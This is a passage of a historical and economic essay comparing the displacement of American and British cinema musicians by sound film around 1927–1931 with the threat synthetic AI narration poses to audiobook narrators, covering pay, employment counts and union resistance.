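# Cinema musicians and audiobook narrators: two cases of machines replacing performers

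## Live performance, recordings and synthetic voices

Cinemas hired musicians to accompany silent films. From 1927 American cinemas, and soon British ones, installed equipment that played a recorded score in time with the picture, and by the early 1930s most of those musicians had lost that work. Audiobook narrators now face competition from software. Since 2020 several large technology companies have offered programs that read books aloud well enough for the recordings to be sold, and some of these programs imitate a particular person's voice.

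Displacement means the loss of paid work to a machine that either plays a recording or generates the sound itself. It does not include work lost to a recession, even when the same people lose it. This definition is harder to apply than to state, in large part because of how the two trades hire and pay people.

### The musician in the pit

Accompaniment ranged from one pianist to an orchestra of thirty or more. *Strike Up the Orchestra* (Kramer, 2019) cites a 1922 poll of theater owners in which solo piano came far ahead of everything else. Most films arrived without their own score, and players normally worked from cue sheets that matched pieces of music to scenes.

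One pianist, whose memoir American Heritage published as *In The Pit*, started in 1923 at the Eagle Theater in Brooklyn while still in high school. The pianist played for three hours at a time, and a typical afternoon included a cartoon, a serial, a comedy, a newsreel and a feature. Cue sheets usually went missing in transit or in the manager's office, and the pianist did not see the films beforehand. The pianist therefore improvised, using the subtitles and the acting to guess what was coming.

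In the big cities the job looked more like other skilled employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) surveyed cinemas in Washington, D.C., after sound had arrived. The musicians they still employed worked 42 hours a week, spread over seven days, and earned $75 to $90. Orchestra leaders in the three grandest theaters earned $140, while full-time ushers in the same buildings earned about $17. Musicians in the city's separate cinemas for Black audiences had no union, and organists there earned $37.50 for the same 42 hours, about half what organists earned in the white theaters.

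At the white theaters, the owners set wages by collective agreement with the local branch of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union of professional musicians in the United States and Canada. The minimum pay for a given kind of work under such an agreement is called union scale, and an employer may pay more. Time reported that theater musicians in Chicago earned $57.50 to $87.75 a week and wanted a 10 percent raise, while the owners offered 5 percent. Many contracts expired each August 31, according to the film-history chapter *Labor Troubles*, which gave owners a regular date on which to ask for a smaller orchestra. The same chapter notes that the great majority of small-town musicians belonged to no union, so union scale is a fair guide to big-city pay but a poor one to what a small-town pianist earned.

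The need for musicians also depended on the type of cinema. The grandest houses put on vaudeville (variety acts) and sometimes an orchestral concert alongside the film, and a recorded film score did not replace these. Straight picture houses showed only films, so their owners no longer needed a band once films came with recorded music.

### The narrator in the booth

Audiobook narrators mostly work freelance, and the client can change with every book. Many find work through the Audiobook Creation Exchange (ACX), a marketplace that Amazon's audiobook company Audible runs for authors, publishers and narrators. According to ACX's *How it works*, a narrator posts voice samples, records an audition for a particular book and, if the author likes it, negotiates a price and a schedule. The narrator then records the book, edits it and masters it (brings the sound up to a technical standard), and remains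 responsible for the recording until ACX's engineers approve it.

The audiobook staff of SAG-AFTRA, the US union of screen actors, broadcasters and voice performers, reminded narrators in 2016 that outside ACX the union minimum pays only for the reading. Their note appears at the end of *Olga Wilhelmine*, a profile of a member. Under the union's minimums, a narrator either works in a studio with an engineer or records at home, correcting mistakes along the way, and the client should pay separately for editing, mastering and quality control. Most narration now happens remotely rather than in a studio with a producer, according to Backstage's *How to Become an Audiobook Narrator*.

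Narrators usually charge per finished hour, meaning an hour of completed audiobook. Most people need five to seven hours to produce one, according to ACX's *How royalties work*. In *Explaining AI narration*, the trade journalist Rijo (2026) takes typical rates from an ACX blog post: roughly $200 per finished hour for narration and another $200 for editing and mastering, with about 9,300 words to the hour. Someone who does all of that in six hours earns about $67 per hour worked, not counting time spent on unsuccessful auditions.

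A flat fee per finished hour works much like a buyout, the voice trade's term for a single fee that covers all later use of a recording. The narrator earns the same however many copies the book sells. The voice marketplace Voice123 defines a buyout as a flat rate that "buys" the right to use the performer's voice. Whether that includes using the recording to train voice software depends on the wording of the contract.

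The main alternative is a royalty share, in which the narrator receives a percentage of the audiobook's sales. On ACX, the narrator and the rights holder (the author or publisher) split the royalty equally for seven years. This gives the narrator a 25 percent royalty under the terms ACX introduced in May 2026, and 20 percent under the older terms. ACX also offers a deal that combines a smaller fee with the same share.

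Royalty share moves the risk onto the narrator. A narrator writing for Self-Publishing Advice, a site for independent authors, reported that an editor charged $75 per finished hour and a proofer usually $25, so an eight-hour book could cost a narrator $800 before it went on sale. Royalty share paid about $2 per sale at the time, so the first 400 sales only covered those bills. The narrator would need another 800 sales to match a fee of $200 per finished hour.

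Voice work also has union minimum rates, which SAG-AFTRA lists separately for trailers, corporate recordings, dubbing and other categories. These minimums seem to protect pay less on a marketplace such as ACX, where narrators and authors agree on a price for each book. A mixed deal on ACX qualifies for contributions to the union's health and retirement funds only if the fee is at least $100 per finished hour, and ACX counts the contributions as part of that $100.

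### Storing a performance, repeating it, generating one

Live accompaniment requires a musician to be present, but a recording can be played without one. Recording a performance on disc or film takes nothing from the performer, who may well earn a studio fee for it. Any harm comes when someone plays the recording repeatedly in many places, with no performer there to pay.

Well before 1927, some cinema owners used phonographs instead of live musicians, or automatic pianos that played from paper rolls while an attendant pulled cords for gunshots and bells. *Music and Sound in Silent Film* points out that live music had never been strictly necessary. Sound film was a far better substitute because the score ran in step with the picture and every cinema that rented the film got the same performance. A history from Local 802 AFM, the New York City branch of the musicians' union, mentions this consistency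 as one of the advantages of sound film, since an orchestra had played something different every time. The recorded score harmed the musicians more than the actors' speech did. People usually called it "mechanical music", but opponents preferred "canned music".

In 1928 the AFM's president, Joseph Weber, declared, "You cannot mechanize art." This was true in a narrow sense, because an orchestra still had to play each new score once in a studio.

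An audiobook narrator reads a novel once, and listeners play the recording for years. Recorded sound replaced cinema musicians, but audiobook narration would not exist without it, so the two cases are less alike than they first appear.

Synthetic narration, an audiobook voice that software generates from text, differs from sound film in that nobody gave the performance the audience hears. A neural network predicts how each sentence should sound and produces the sound wave. It learns to do this from human recordings, which can include audiobooks. Rijo describes a clause in the distributor Findaway Voices' contract that licensed Apple to train machine-learning models on narrators' files, a practice the two companies agreed to halt in 2023 after talks with SAG-AFTRA.

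Generated speech can take new books away from narrators. Old recordings could not, because a stored reading of one novel is no use for the next. Generated speech also makes it harder to say whose work went into the product. A voice replica imitates one identifiable person, with or without their consent, so it can be traced to that person. A stock synthetic voice belongs to no identifiable person, and developers typically build it from many unnamed speakers. Nobody can tell which sentence of a generated audiobook a given speaker supplied, whereas anyone with the paperwork could find out which orchestra had recorded a film score.

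### Dismissal, lower rates, fewer bookings and closed entry

Even dismissals, the loss that people picture first, were hard to count when the Bureau of Labor Statistics tried to compare theater payrolls in Washington before and after sound film and trace the musicians who were missing. Some theaters had disbanded their orchestras, while others had dismissed more players than they needed to and then hired musicians from elsewhere. Hotels and restaurants had replaced some of their own players with former cinema musicians. The bureau's agent and the union's leaders agreed to count as a "technological casualty" any cinema musician left without a job after October 1930, when a new agreement let the theaters cut their orchestras. That was a sensible rule, but it leaves out hotel musicians who were replaced by cinema musicians, even though they arguably lost their jobs because of sound film too.

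A performer can also keep the work and earn less for it. Payroll counts don't show this, so the evidence has to be the pay for the same work at different dates, meaning weekly scale for a musician or the fee per finished hour for comparable books. According to *Labor Troubles*, the St. Louis musicians gave up on a raise in 1928 and accepted a cut of $13 a week. Pay rates alone, however, would not show the losses under most of the contracts that the AFM had renegotiated by August of that year, which kept the existing scale but made the orchestras smaller.

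Freelancers usually lose work by getting fewer jobs rather than by being dismissed. A narrator who recorded twelve books last year and seven this year is still a narrator in any census of occupations, and may charge the same rate. A count of jobs or finished hours per person would show the loss. Union membership is no substitute for that count, because members may work mainly in other jobs. The musicians' branch in Washington included government employees, clerks, salesmen and students who played for extra money, so its membership roll gave little idea of how much anyone was playing.

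When a machine arrives in a trade, the workers already there, or incumbents, may do tolerably well while newcomers find no first job. These newcomers are hard to study because there is no list of them to follow up. Counts of first jobs and new members would help, ideally by age and over many years. Incumbents sometimes restrict entry themselves. In the mid-1930s Local 802 AFM raised its initiation fee to $100 and admitted no more than 20 new members a month.

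Olga Wilhelmine, a New Orleans actor whom SAG-AFTRA profiled in 2016, became an audiobook narrator without a demo reel. She recorded an audition for a romance novel on her phone, won the job, and finished four books within two and a half months. If authors of modestly budgeted romances turn to software, openings like this for newcomers will disappear first, and the loss will not show up in established narrators' earnings.

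### What a fall in employment leaves open

Even an accurate count of lost jobs does not show why they were lost. Ewan Clague, then at Yale University, explained the problem in a memorandum for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931). Jobs disappear because of the seasons, slumps, long-run changes such as mechanization or the decline of an industry, and friction in matching people to vacancies. One cause can also be mistaken for another. Suppose a firm installs labor-saving machinery in good times. Because business is growing, nobody loses a job. When trade later turns down, the firm lays off the workers it no longer needs, and the slump appears to be the cause. When a new machine and a slump arrive together, as sound film and the Depression nearly did, losses caused by the slump can instead be blamed on the machine.

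Clague thought a worker "a very poor judge" of the reasons for a layoff. Firms tend to lay off the least efficient workers first, and after a long search for work these people may blame themselves rather than the machine. He wanted researchers to start from a specific layoff, establish why it happened, and only then trace the people who lost their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose Washington for a related reason. It believed the slump had hurt the city less than any other of its size, and every cinema there had converted to sound.

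Most places had no such convenient evidence. In July 1931 a British member of parliament asked how many musicians were out of work and how far talking films were responsible. The Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, could answer the first part using figures from the employment exchanges, but she had no information on the second (Hansard, 1931).

Izod's *Screen Tests* describes British cinema musicians in the mid-1920s, before sound film, as short of work and facing falling pay, with employers ignoring a legal ruling against the seven-day week. Part of any later decline may have been a continuation of this trend.

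The cause of a single dismissal can be just as ambiguous. Harvard Business Reports' *Chain Theaters, Incorporated* (1930) describes an American theater, under an invented name, that showed vaudeville and sound films in 1929. It had gone from two shows a day to three because of weak demand for vaudeville, competition from cinemas that ran films continuously, and the arrival of sound. Its 20 musicians each asked for $45 more a week. The company considered refusing, but also considered dropping vaudeville and dismissing the orchestra. If it had dismissed them, a statistician would probably have attributed the 20 lost jobs to sound film. Sound film did make it possible to run the theater without them, but the wage demand prompted the decision, and the decline of vaudeville made the orchestra easier to give up.

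Lost work is even harder to attribute to machines in the case of narrators, because they are usually not laid off. A book simply goes to someone else or to software. The number of synthetic audiobooks does not show how much work narrators have lost, since most books never earn enough to justify a narrator's fee, and a synthetic edition of one of those displaces nobody. Steady employment does not show that narrators are unaffected either, because a growing audience for audiobooks could keep them as busy as before while software took work they would otherwise have had.

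## How many cinema musicians lost their jobs, and what became of them

The best national count of theater musicians comes from a union levy. The AFM collected 2 percent of theater musicians' earnings for a defense fund, which paid for its publicity campaign against mechanical music. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found the number of musicians who paid the levy in the AFM treasurer's report and published it in August 1931, in a study of the amusement industry. In November the Bureau published a more detailed study of Washington, D.C., where its agent had visited about 50 of the musicians who had lost their jobs.

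### The national count

In 1928–29, 19,780 theater musicians paid the levy. The number fell to 13,860 in 1929–30 and to 9,795 in 1930–31. The bureau printed the two-year loss as 9,885, but its figures give 9,985. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, repeats the misprint. Either way, about half the jobs had gone. The AFM's New York branch reported a similar fall, from 3,200 theater musicians in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

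Sound equipment spread over the same years. The bureau counted 140 sound machines in the United States in August 1927, 1,300 equipped theaters in January 1929, and 13,128 out of 21,993 theaters in January 1931. Theaters without the equipment were running out of new films. American production went from almost entirely silent in 1927 to almost entirely sound by 1931, according to *Measuring the evolution of camera distance across a century of film* (2026).

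Leaving aside running costs, the owner of a large theater could recover the price of the equipment in about four months by dismissing a small orchestra. TIME's *Music* (1929) put the equipment at $13,500 to $15,500 for a theater with 2,500 to 3,500 seats, while an orchestra of 15 players at $60 a week each cost $46,800 a year.

The levy figures give only a rough estimate of how many jobs were lost. They leave out non-union musicians, who were the great majority in small towns. They also seem to include players in vaudeville and stage theaters, which were in trouble for other reasons. The number of theaters that could host a touring play fell from about 1,500 in 1917 to fewer than 500 by 1927, before sound film had any effect.

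The series also starts too late and ends too early to cover every dismissal. As many as 2,600 theater musicians were already looking for work by the end of 1928, according to *Labor Troubles*. Nearly 9,000 theaters still had no sound equipment in January 1931, so more dismissals probably followed. Later levy payments are not comparable because the AFM extended the levy in 1932 to traveling dance, hotel and restaurant bands, according to the union's own paper, International Musician (1932).

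*President Weber's Annual Report* (1931) estimated that about 60,000 of the AFM's 140,000 members made their whole living from music, and that a third of these worked in theaters until the beginning of 1928. That makes about 20,000, close to the first levy count. Allegro's *Music History* (2010), summarizing the work of the historian Robin D. G. Kelley, gives a figure of about 22,000 musicians in cinema pits in 1926. If roughly 9,800 still had theater work in 1930–31, about 10,000 to 12,000 union members had lost it, or at least one in six of those who made their whole living from music.

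The federal census is not much help here because its enumerators recorded people's usual occupation, whether or not they had work, and did so in April 1930, six months before the Washington dismissals.

Estimates at the time varied widely. In August 1928 Weber said that the union had lost only about 350 jobs nationally. In 1929 a rival body, the Musical Mutual Protective Union, claimed 35,000 unemployed, while the AFM put the number at 3,000. TIME printed 35,000 as an estimate of the musicians put out of work by sound film. This cannot be right for union members, since it exceeds the number of them who had ever worked in theaters by more than 10,000. It could be right only if an enormous number of non-union players had also lost their jobs, and there is no count of those. Later in 1929 Weber put the jobless at 10,000 in an interview for TIME's *Music*. That was high for 1929 if the levy figures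 are right, but close to the total two years later.

Many of these jobs were quite new. Before the cinema, according to Weber, professional musicians with theater jobs had made up hardly 10 percent of the union's members. Thousands of small cinemas then opened within a few years, and at first there were far too few organists for them. Musicians learned the organ to fill these jobs, and by the time sound film began to replace them, there were plenty of organists, many of whom had trained for cinema work.

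### Washington, October 1930

The first Washington theater installed sound equipment in December 1927, and by the middle of 1930 every cinema in the city had it. Some small theaters could not afford the change and closed. Musicians in the white theaters, however, mostly kept their jobs until October 1930, when the local branch of the AFM signed a new agreement with the Theater Owners' Association. Job cuts then took effect everywhere at once.

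The delay came from the way the union bargained. AFM branches set wages and fixed the number of musicians that each type of theater had to employ, and many also insisted on contracts for a whole season. An owner with a new sound system might therefore have to keep paying an orchestra that had little to do. At the Strand in Akron, Ohio, TIME found musicians whose contract required them to sit in the pit for three hours on weekdays and six on Sundays, although they played for only 15 minutes a day.

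The bureau compared the number of permanent musicians before and after the agreement:

| Type of theater | Theaters | Before | After | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White: downtown, with stage shows | 3 | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| White: large downtown straight picture houses | 5 | 58 | 8 | 50 |
| White: small downtown straight picture houses | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| White: large neighborhood straight picture houses | 11 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
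| White: small neighborhood straight picture houses | 12 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| **All white theaters** | **36** | **170** | **70** | **100** |
| Black: larger picture houses | 5 | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Black: smaller picture houses | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **All Black theaters** | **12** | **23** | **2** | **21** |

The white theaters also dropped eight relief musicians, who had filled in on the regular players' days off. This brings the loss to 108 jobs, slightly over 60 percent. The three theaters with stage shows could reduce their orchestras by another six players in summer.

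Musicians in the Black theaters, none of which put on stage shows, lost 91 percent of their jobs. The loss was nearly the same in the white straight picture houses, which went from 92 permanent musicians to nine, all of them organists, a drop of 90 percent. The white theaters as a whole lost a much smaller share, almost entirely because the orchestras in the three big downtown theaters still had stage shows to play for.

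These figures also show that Washington theaters with stage shows lost more than a fifth of their musicians. This corrects the bureau's August study, which had stated that sound film had no effect on the number of musicians in such theaters. Evidently an orchestra could be smaller once it no longer accompanied the film, even if the vaudeville acts still needed one.

The Washington musicians' losses were mainly lost jobs, and pay held up for those who stayed. Orchestra players in the three big theaters averaged $80 a week, and the eight organists in the large downtown picture houses about $72. Several of the dismissed musicians had earned similar amounts, between $58 and $75. The bureau did not publish musicians' average pay before the agreement, so there may have been a small cut. Weber credited the union's publicity campaign with preventing a general attack on theater wages.

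### The 101 musicians whom the bureau traced

The bureau tried to find out what had happened to 101 white musicians by the following year. This is fewer than 108, presumably because the bureau was now counting people left without a theater job rather than posts cut. It did not trace the 21 musicians from the Black theaters.

Only 11 of the 101 had found full-time work in music, mainly in hotels and restaurants. Another 19 had part-time work, such as teaching or playing on the radio, and 21 had taken up other occupations. Twenty-two had found no job since their dismissal. Of these, 13 depended on a husband, wife or child, and nine had no support. Twenty had left the city, some for a job and others to look for one. The remaining eight had left the union, and the bureau could not find them.

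Of the 73 musicians who had not moved away or disappeared, 15 percent had full-time work in music and 30 percent had no work. Those who left may have done better or worse. Some foreign-born players went back to Europe, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*, but French musicians already feared for their own jobs and resented the arrivals.

Musicians who moved to other occupations usually earned much less. One organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher at a theater for $10, plus $15 for doing its advertising, and later became assistant manager elsewhere at $40. Another organist, a widow with two children, had earned $42.50. She took a department store job at $16, then moved to a clothing store, where she averaged about $25. Even after their second move, both earned only roughly 60 percent of their old pay.

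The people who did well had usually begun another career before October 1930, so they had already done most of the work of changing occupation. One man had been studying law while he played, and he started work as a lawyer a week after the theater dismissed him. He earned less than he had as a musician but preferred his prospects. A pianist had run an advertising business since 1927, and it grew by more than half once he could give it his full attention.

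Part-time music work kept people in the profession but did not support them properly. One former theater player, who had earned $75 a week, now taught at a college for about $40 a month during term and made less than $20 a week from private lessons. He wanted to return to his earlier trade as a machinist. A violinist who had led several orchestras combined band work with a job in a music shop for $25 a week. At 53, he feared that his age would keep him out of a permanent orchestra.

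Skill offered little protection. A musician who had played with the singer Chaliapin at the opera in Petrograd lost the theater job he had held for 11 years. He put $5,000 into a music shop that was doing badly, and he was living off the capital. One of his sons, who was married, had lost his job the same month and was living with his parents, entirely dependent on them.

The bureau printed 17 cases from the visits and called them a representative cross-section. It included none of the 11 musicians with full-time music jobs, so the published cases give a gloomier picture than the whole group would. The agent found only two or three families in dire need, but most of the musicians disliked their new circumstances and hoped to return to music.

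Cinema musicians who lost their jobs had little reason to expect to find work as musicians again. The Washington branch of the American Federation of Musicians had 443 members who regarded music as their main living, and only 210 had permanent or temporary jobs as musicians. The others taught, played occasionally, or had no work. Another 305 members had other occupations but could compete for the same engagements. Some musicians held two jobs, which left fewer openings for the rest.

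### Projectionists, radio and film studios

Sound film greatly benefited the projection workers in the same theaters. The 36 white theaters had 69 licensed projectionists and 34 assistants before it arrived, and 107 licensed projectionists and no assistants afterwards. The assistants had earned about $15 a week on average, and promotion raised their minimum wage to between $40 and $85, depending on the theater. For men who already had a license, the average basic wage rose from $65 to $85 in the large downtown picture houses, but only from $40 to $42.75 in the smallest neighborhood ones.

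Early sound systems put projectionists in a strong bargaining position. Many systems played the sound from separate discs, which an operator had to keep in step with the picture while also controlling the volume. A theater could open without an orchestra but not without a projectionist. In most theaters with a union agreement, two licensed men now did the work that one man and a boy had done.

The national employment gain is harder to establish. The five large theater circuits claimed that sound had created more jobs for projectionists than it had destroyed for musicians. Figures from Washington make this doubtful. The number of licensed projectionists there rose by 38, but 34 of them had already worked in the booths as assistants, so the theaters employed only four more people than before. If the circuits counted every second operator as a new job, their total included many promotions. The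 stagehands' and projectionists' union grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. Its president attributed the increase entirely to new projectionists, but some of those could also have been promoted assistants.

The new jobs in the projection booth did not go to musicians. The two unions had agreed to support each other's strikes, but they had no arrangement for moving musicians into projection work.

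The bureau's Washington study was done at a very favorable time for projectionists, who did not keep all their gains either. As sound printed on film replaced discs, the work became easier and owners wanted fewer, cheaper operators. Many projectionists lost their second man when contracts began to expire in August 1930, and those in New York accepted a 25 percent pay cut over two years, according to *Labor Troubles*.

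Radio was the only part of the amusement industry where the bureau saw growing demand for musicians. One Washington station paid local players $3,895 in 1929 and $8,133 in 1930. In the first eight months of 1931 it paid $35,331, or about $4,400 a month. These payments replaced only part of the lost income. At $60 a week, the 100 permanent jobs that the white theaters cut would have paid about $26,000 a month.

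Radio work was also thinly spread. The station paid 81 musicians a total of $5,086 over four weeks in April 1931, or an average of about $16 a week each. The bureau could not find out whether they were unemployed theater musicians or people who already had another job.

Weber estimated that 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from radio, not counting featured stars. Film studios also needed players to record scores, and in April 1929 the New York Times suggested this was good news for the profession. But TIME reported the next month that the main studios wanted only 150 to 175 musicians a week. They paid very well, at $350 to $600, and took only the best players. By 1930 Weber counted about 250 studio musicians in Hollywood. Even if former theater musicians had taken every radio and studio job, those jobs would have replaced about one in 12 of the theater jobs lost.

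Symphony orchestras could not hire the rest, either. Each employed about 100 players and depended on rich donors, and by May 1929 they had 20 applicants for every vacancy.

### Sound film or the Depression

The strongest reason to blame sound film for the dismissals is that musicians were losing their jobs while the economy was growing. In November 1928, almost a year before the stock market crash, Variety (1928) reported that about 125 musicians had lost their jobs at the Loew's cinemas in and around New York, and at least 100 more elsewhere. Most of the New York players were still out of work.

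Cinemas were also busier than ever. In July 1929 a senior executive at the Fox studio said they were doing 30 percent more business than in 1928. According to Allegro, weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. Such figures are rough, and Weber gave only 16 million for the United States and Canada in 1931. *Boom to Bust* notes that the crash hit Hollywood later than most businesses, and Lorence dates the film companies' heaviest losses to 1931 and 1932. The slump can therefore have caused only a small part of the fall of 5,920 in the number of levy payers between 1928–29 and 1929–30.

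The further fall of 4,065 by 1930–31 is harder to explain. By then the slump was reaching the cinemas, and owners who wanted to save money dropped vaudeville first, along with the musicians who accompanied it. Some of these jobs would have survived in a better economy. But contracts had delayed the effect of sound. The Washington dismissals came a year after the crash, but the machines that made them possible had been running for months or years. Losses caused by sound film therefore appear in the Depression years, and anyone who simply compared dates would blame the slump too much.

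In Washington, theaters with stage shows mostly kept their large, expensive orchestras, while theaters that showed only films dismissed almost all their musicians, down to single organists. Projectionists in the same buildings kept their jobs and got a raise. This pattern is a second kind of evidence that recorded scores caused the dismissals. It is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of customers, which would have given owners a reason to cut those large orchestras.

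The study still has weaknesses. The bureau believed that the Depression had spared Washington but gave no figures to support this. Because every cinema had converted, the study had no silent theaters for comparison. The owners may also have bargained harder in October 1930 than they would have in a boom. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the number of players the three big theaters kept than on the near-total loss of jobs in the straight picture houses.

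The follow-up is much less useful for separating the effects of sound film from those of the Depression. The musicians lost their jobs to sound film, but they had to look for new work in 1931, when hotels, shops and offices were all short of money. Many of the 22 without jobs would probably have found work ten years earlier. Fewer than half of the branch's professional members had work as musicians, but the bureau gave no earlier figure for comparison.

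*Labor Troubles* concludes that the Depression finished off the theater musicians. The Depression explains their poor chances of returning to theaters better than it explains their dismissals, which were well under way by 1928. In June 1931 Weber was still telling the union's convention that audiences were tiring of sound films and that theaters would hire more musicians again. Delegates debated abolishing the 2 percent levy and decided it was the wrong time, according to International Musician's *The Chattanooga Convention* (1931). But even if audiences had wanted orchestras back, the theater companies were about to enter their two worst years.

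## How musicians' unions fought sound film in the United States and Britain

Weber's June 1931 forecast repeated an earlier one. *The Birth of the Talkies* reports that when theaters began dismissing players, he assured AFM members that theaters would return to live performers in about a year. If he was right, the sensible course was to keep as many musicians as possible on the payroll until audiences lost interest in sound. The union's local branches tried to do this with methods that had worked in the silent era.

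### Strikes and standby orchestras

Before sound film, musicians could badly hurt a theater by striking. Silent films were poor entertainment without music, and a theater that closed for a night could never recover that night's takings, whereas a factory could make up lost output later. Weber thought this gave musicians far more power in a strike than most workers had. Musicians lost this power once theaters could play recorded scores.

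Union branches therefore began to demand pay for musicians whom theater owners no longer needed. They had a precedent in radio. When a theater played its audience a live broadcast of another theater's orchestra, the Chicago branch insisted that an orchestra of the same size sit silent in the receiving theater. The New York branch drafted similar terms for sound film, according to *Labor Troubles*. It wanted $200 a week for each musician, with no requirement to play.

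The longest fight took place in St. Louis. In the autumn of 1927, musicians at the Skouras brothers' Grand Central theater demanded pay for the weeks when it showed films with Vitaphone, Warner Bros.' system of sound on disc. They had a precedent, having received seven weeks' full salary for sitting idle the year before. Musicians also picketed the Idlewild Theater in East St. Louis, and workers in other trades refused to cross the picket line. In February 1928 someone bombed the Idlewild, and the police blamed labor activists. The union called off the strike in March, when the Skouras brothers agreed to stop dismissing orchestras wholesale. The Grand Central kept seven players, who earned a week's pay for playing two or three minutes between films.

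The pickets soon returned. The branch hired trucks with loudspeakers, went on local radio, and gave an outdoor concert so that the public could compare live music with the mechanical kind. In July the police arrested several pickets in a scuffle over "littering." The contract that followed cut pay by $13, guaranteed only five players per theater, and lasted only a year. The branch settled in December 1929 for what *Labor Troubles* calls "a few face-saving concessions." That account relies heavily on Film Daily, a trade paper for theater owners, so it may be unfair to the strikers, particularly about the bombing.

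In other cities the branches asked for higher pay or larger orchestras. In the summer of 1928 musicians in Des Moines and Omaha struck, asking $90 instead of the usual $60 for sound film programs. In Seattle the branch demanded a 15-piece orchestra at the United Artists Theater. The manager, John Danz, had offered eight players and closed the theater rather than agree. Someone dynamited three of Danz's theaters. In September 700 musicians picketed in Chicago during a three-day strike. According to Allegro, the layoffs continued.

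Standby pay in effect fined cinema owners for showing sound films, but they could stop paying it as soon as the contract ran out.

### San Francisco, 1929

In May 1929 the San Francisco branch turned to the courts, suing Allied Amusements Industries for an order to stop its theaters from using sound equipment unless they also employed organists or orchestras. The union meant the suit as a test case for theaters across the country. A win would have made live musicians a legal requirement even after a contract expired, but the suit failed.

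Two months after the lawsuit, the 20 musicians at a vaudeville theater in the same city each demanded $45 more a week for playing a third daily show. According to Harvard Business Reports (1930), they had not threatened to strike, but the theater chain's executives wanted to be ready in case they did. The demand came to $900 a week, in a business where music typically made up about 14 percent of operating costs.

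Some executives wanted to refuse and expected the players to back down, because the vaudeville performers had accepted the third show and sound film had weakened musicians' bargaining power everywhere. But musicians in other cities had struck over similar demands, and stagehands or other theater workers had sometimes joined them, although the AFM had stayed neutral. A strike would also force the chain to break its long-standing policy against hiring non-union players, which could cause trouble at its other theaters. The executives worried less about bad publicity because they thought Californians were fairly indifferent to unions.

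The general manager proposed to avoid the problem by dropping vaudeville. The orchestra had no long-term contract, so the company could dismiss it on two weeks' notice, and the company had enough good films on order to fill the program. A second executive agreed for the time being, but he suspected that audiences would want orchestras and stage shows again once the novelty of sound wore off. According to Harvard Business Reports, he could name several theaters that had tried showing only films and then gone back. So in 1929 at least one employer, as well as the union, thought Weber's forecast might be right.

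The company could have a cheaper show running at the theater within two weeks, so the musicians' main remaining threat was that they might cause trouble at the chain's other theaters.

### The Music Defense League

Weber thought pickets and boycotts would only advertise sound films. He also doubted that people would give up a pleasure out of sympathy for workers whom a machine had replaced. The union had to persuade audiences that recorded music cheated them too. It first tried to make its case on the radio but failed. Weber blamed the broadcasters' close ties to film companies and their lack of sympathy for a union. The union then turned to newspaper advertising.

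The first advertisement with a robot appeared in some 600 newspapers in the second half of 1929. Time described the robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The union planned a series in 800 newspapers, according to Harvard Business Reports. In 1930 the union founded the Music Defense League, which readers could join by mailing in a coupon. The league spent over $500,000, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. Later advertisements showed the robot feeding instruments into a meat grinder, nursing a baby that represented the future audience, and courting a reluctant muse.

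Weber claimed that millions of people had joined the league. This was a weak form of pressure, because readers who mailed the coupon to join did not commit to anything and could still go to sound films.

Weber's best evidence that the advertisements worked came from a columnist in the trade magazine Printers' Ink, who described regular filmgoers who had never minded whether the music came from a phonograph or an orchestra but were now "beginning to care." Weber also pointed out that audiences had tired of filmed musicals. The production of recorded music for theaters had fallen by as much as 75 percent in some cases, and songwriters were leaving Hollywood. He gave the advertisements most of the credit. But people tired of filmed musicals could still go to talking dramas, and a drama with hardly any music did not need a pit orchestra either.

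The conductor Walter Damrosch, who worked for the National Broadcasting Company, publicly advised the union to give up. He compared its campaign to the hand weavers' resistance to machinery and predicted that recorded and broadcast music would create an audience for new symphony orchestras. The union replied that machines may benefit everyone when they make necessities cheaper, but that mechanizing an art only makes it worse. It also made the more practical argument that, outside the symphony orchestras, the best players had worked in theaters because theaters offered the steadiest jobs. Without those jobs, fewer people would train as musicians, and there would be nobody to play in the new orchestras Damrosch predicted. This concern was reasonable, but it gave filmgoers no immediate reason to avoid the cinema.

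Some members doubted that the money was well spent. In the same issue of the union's paper as Weber's report, A. J. Myers of Toledo wrote that only 19 musicians still worked in theaters in his city of 300,000. He wanted the union to control playing for recordings instead. Dividing the $500,000 among 10,000 displaced musicians would have given each only $50, less than a week's pay for many of them.

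### The strike threat of 1930

The union got a quicker result when it threatened to stop work everywhere at once. As the 1929–30 season ended, the five leading theater companies agreed to hire only as many musicians as they thought they needed and to stop offering season-long contracts. If a union branch could not settle with one company, the others would not settle with it either. Theater employers also asked branches for lower wages, longer hours, free rehearsals and unpaid overtime.

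Weber told the branches to refuse any cut in wages or conditions and wrote to the head of each company. He was prepared to call a strike of every musician still working in a theater. Five days later the companies met him and dropped their demands on wages and hours. They did not concede on the size of orchestras or the length of contracts, which each branch had to negotiate for itself. Weber had left these two points out of his letter so that branches could fight over them if they chose. The Washington agreement of October 1930 was one of the results.

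The companies could afford this settlement because the wage of each remaining player mattered much less to them once they were free to decide how many to employ. Weber thought they had been wise to concentrate on the number of players. He admitted that no strike had closed a single theater in the disputes that followed in Philadelphia, Detroit, Boston and other cities.

These contracts are the best argument for the union's resistance as a whole. Many theaters installed sound partway through a season or a multi-year contract, and the AFM refused to let branches cancel. Owners who did not want to keep paying idle musicians had to buy them out for $200 to $46,000, depending on the number of players. The largest sum was about a year's pay for a 15-piece orchestra at $60 a week each. Some branches escaped the effects of sound until the 1930–31 season. Weber also claimed that negotiation had made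 the companies keep considerably more players than they had first intended, though he gave no figures.

The advertisements are harder to credit with any of this. Weber believed they had protected wages by showing employers that the union was still powerful, but he was defending an expensive campaign to the delegates who would decide whether to continue it. The strike threat is a simpler explanation. The theaters that still had orchestras mostly needed them for stage shows, so a national strike would have hurt those theaters.

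### New York, 1936–37

Members of Local 802, the New York branch, had doubted the advertising from the beginning. Weber discussed it with them in March 1929 but failed to persuade them. A committee of ten then drew up other proposals, including adding 25 percent to the price of recorded music and collecting royalties on sound films. The money would go to a relief fund for musicians, much like the funds the AFM won after its recording ban of 1942.

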